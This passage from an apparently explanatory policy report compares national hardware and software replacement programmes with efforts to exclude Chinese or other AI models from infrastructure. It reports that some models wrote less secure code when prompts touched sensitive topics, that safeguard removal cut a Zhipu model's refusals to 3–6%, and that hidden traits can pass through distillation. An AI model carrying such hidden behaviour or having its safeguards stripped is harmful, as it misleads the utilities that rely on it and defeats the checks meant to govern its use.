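China's effort is much larger. Lin (2024), in *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology*, reported that a secret 2022 directive, Document 79, requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. Officials showed it only to senior people and didn't let them make copies. The public version, which CSET has translated, doesn't mention removing foreign software, so the main evidence for the deadline is the accounts of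 people who spoke to the newspaper.

Chinese state-owned companies must report their progress every quarter, but the government doesn't publish the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *China wants to rid itself of Western tech by 2027*. Neither total spending nor any list of exceptions is public. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2024 that domestic products had already replaced most Western software suppliers. This may be truer of office software than of control systems. A government plan for 2025 and 2026 still called for replacing more imported chips and industrial control systems (CSET's *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information*).

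China has separate rules for hardware in government offices. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that offices had three years to replace foreign computers and software, and in 2024 that new purchasing guidelines steered them away from Intel and AMD processors. The 2024 report suggests that the offices had not finished within the three years.

### Russia's postponed ban

Russia's programme comes closest to a ban written for critical infrastructure. In March 2022, a month after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin signed a decree that barred state bodies and many state-owned companies from buying foreign software for their most important infrastructure without permission. The decree also banned them from using foreign software there from 1 January 2025.

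Siemens and other Western suppliers were leaving Russia, so many plants lost support for their equipment well before the ban took effect. This gave operators an unusually strong reason to hurry, but many still missed the deadline. A law passed in April 2025 extended the requirement to other owners of important infrastructure and let the government set new dates. The digital ministry then proposed 1 January 2028, with extensions to 2030 for some operators. A separate rule gives operators until 2030 to move to approved combinations of hardware and software.

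There is no reliable public figure for what this has cost or how many operators have finished.

| Country | Order | Main deadline | Spending | Share completed | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, with federal money | May 2026 | $4.98 billion approved, $1.5 billion in claims accepted | 42% of projects in June 2026 | Extensions for 26 companies |
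| Britain | Remove Huawei from 5G | End of 2027 | £2 billion expected | Not public | Core deadline extended; BT missed it anyway |
| China | Replace foreign software in state-owned companies | 2027 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Russia | Stop using foreign software in important infrastructure | January 2025, then 2028 proposed | No reliable total | No reliable figure | Possible extensions to 2030 |

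### How far the comparison with AI holds

Separating infrastructure from AI would meet some of the same difficulties. Operators have to replace equipment while customers are using it, small operators need outside money, and deadlines slip. The American programme has taken six years since Congress first funded it, and the networks it covers belong mostly to small companies.

But the telecom programmes had two advantages over an attempt to exclude AI. A Huawei radio has a serial number and stands on a known mast, so an inspector can confirm that it has been removed. The carrier can then buy an equivalent from Nokia or Ericsson, whereas nobody sells a full set of control equipment made without any help from AI. Ericsson's own programmers may well use AI assistants, so a carrier that switches from Huawei to Ericsson changes the country its equipment comes from but may still be buying equipment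 made with AI.

A national replacement programme can bring infrastructure closer to frontier AI. A Chinese power company that gives up an American database might buy one from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen AI models, or Huawei, which makes AI chips. The new operating systems also share code with systems used elsewhere. Kylin, which many Chinese state bodies use, and Russia's Astra Linux both build on Linux, so they can take in the same AI-assisted kernel changes as other Linux systems.

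Isolating a network from foreign networks and American suppliers doesn't keep AI out of it either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one Chinese military project called for models from four domestic developers on a network with no internet connection.

A utility can switch off a hosted AI assistant in a minute, while removing a Huawei radio means sending someone up a mast. Unlike the radio, though, an AI feature can return with the next software update.

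### Chinese models in American products

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, think AI models are spreading as Huawei's equipment once did. On 20 November 2026 they published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises their finding that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

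The investigation focused on three companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the original model.

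None of the three is a utility, and a download count doesn't show how many models have reached power stations. Cursor is the most relevant case because a vendor of control-room software could use it to write code without knowing that a Chinese model was involved.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and building up American open-weight models. The chairmen warn that if Chinese models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

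DoorDash's experience only partly supports this. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately. Removal would take longer in infrastructure. Suppose our town's alarm program contains a Chinese model, and the vendor needs six months to replace and retest it. If the town installs updates only once a year, it could wait another 12 months, or 18 in total. The government would also first have to find out which products contained such a model, which the House Homeland Security Committee admits is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

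### The case for using them

Companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and perform well. Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Their only costs are computing and their own engineers. Bot Mutiny notes that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes experts who say restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026)). China has an obvious interest in making that argument, but the ranking gives it some support.

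Control may matter more to a utility than cost. The order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June wouldn't have affected a waterworks running Qwen on its own workstation. If dependence on the supplier is the only concern, a downloaded Chinese model is therefore safer than a hosted American one.

Keeping a Chinese model offline would stop it from sending data to China, but it could still write flawed code. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A request about a pump timer would rarely mention such topics, but the finding shows that a model can behave differently in situations that ordinary tests don't cover.

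Access to future versions is less certain. The chairmen write that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A utility would keep its old copy in either case, but it might have to choose between keeping an ageing model and switching suppliers.

A ban would also not stop attackers from using the excluded models. The committees report that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which can build complete cyberattacks by itself, refused about 95% of harmful requests at first, but only 3% to 6% after roughly $4,400 of work to remove its safeguards. Someone who wants to break into a waterworks can download that model even if the waterworks is barred from using it.

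### Bans already in force

The strictest American ban so far targets one company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, as well as other companies' products built with its models, and to remove any they already have. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order dates from July 2026 and became public in October. Agencies can ask for exceptions. The order doesn't cover national security systems, although the defence department has its own ban on Chinese models.

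*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products that use DeepSeek as a major tracking challenge. An agency can search its contracts for the name DeepSeek, but the search won't find a help-desk program that uses a renamed copy.

The order presumably applies to federal power agencies such as the Bonneville Power Administration, but not to a town's waterworks. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill in Congress, would bar federal agencies from using models from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (PYMNTS). It had not passed when Moolenaar welcomed the DeepSeek order in October (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026), and it wouldn't bind private utilities either. According to the analyst Paul Triolo, cited by Tech Policy Press, a presidential order could take the form of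 a ban limited to critical infrastructure.

### Claude at the defence department

The US defence department's attempt to remove Claude, an American model made by Anthropic, is a better test of how long removal takes, because the department knew which supplier it wanted to exclude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused.

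On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ended on 2 September.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review, and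 the appeals court delayed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. More than three weeks after the 180 days ended, Huamani described the removal as still under way. The department has apparently not published how many systems it has removed Claude from, and the lawsuits may have slowed the work, so the case doesn't give a firm figure for how long removal takes.

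It does show that a supplier is harder to remove from contractors' products than from direct contracts. Since November 2024, the software company Palantir has offered Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies inside its own products. The department can stop paying Anthropic in a day, but a contractor whose product uses Claude has to connect another model and test whether it works as well. A large customer can make its contractors do this, but our town can't, and it may not know which model its integrator uses.

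The dispute also shows that a government may exclude a model for reasons other than flaws in the model, in this case a disagreement over contract terms. In June, while the defence department was removing Claude, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a group that included infrastructure providers. An engineering company that works for both a power grid and the military might have to use Claude on one contract and keep it out of the other.

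### Why a model's origin is hard to establish

To enforce a ban on models from a particular country, somebody has to determine where a model comes from. This is easiest when a vendor has fine-tuned an open-weight model, meaning trained it further. The new model's weights usually stay close to the original's, so a laboratory that has both files can often match them. If a vendor offers its model only as a hosted service, outsiders don't get the file and have to rely on leaks, technical traces or the model's style of answering, as they did with Cursor.

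Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, makes the question harder. Suppose a company wants a small model that can repair PLC programs. It sends 100,000 faulty programs to a stronger model, saves the corrected versions, and trains the small model to predict them one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the small model to give the stronger model's words higher probabilities, until it answers much as the stronger model would.

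The finished model contains none of the stronger model's weights, so comparing the two files may not show that one was distilled from the other. The stronger model's owner might have noticed the 100,000 requests, but O'Brien reports for the Associated Press that unauthorised distillation is hard to distinguish from the huge volume of legitimate use. The requests can also come from many accounts. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and the House chairmen say major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

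Asking a model where it came from doesn't help much. DeepSeek's model often identified itself as ChatGPT. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* takes this as a sign of how much OpenAI output the model had learned from. But the internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so a model could learn to use the name without deliberate distillation.

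Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. The effect generally did not appear unless both models had started from the same base model. A hidden preference for insecure code might spread the same way between two models built on Qwen, even if engineers had checked every line of the training data.

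A law that bans Chinese models would have to define them. If the ban covers only models that Chinese companies trained, an American vendor could distil Qwen into a new model and sell it as its own. If the ban also covers any model that has learned from a Chinese model's output, vendors would struggle to prove that their products comply, because such output is now widespread on the web. Either version would also ban a Chinese model distilled from Claude, even though many of its abilities came from an American model.

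The chairmen want an AI bill of materials to record the models behind each product. That would help when vendors are honest and know which models they use, but a vendor that bought its model from another company could list only what that company had told it. Buyers could write penalties for false entries into contracts, but a small utility would rarely have the evidence to claim them.

A rule that keeps every language model out of the control loop would be easier to enforce than one based on a model's country of origin. An inspector at our pumping station would only have to check whether the PLC runs a language model, and most PLCs are far too small to hold one. The inspector would need to know a model's origin only in the control room and offices, where the utility allows AI, though a hosted product may include no information about the model it uses.
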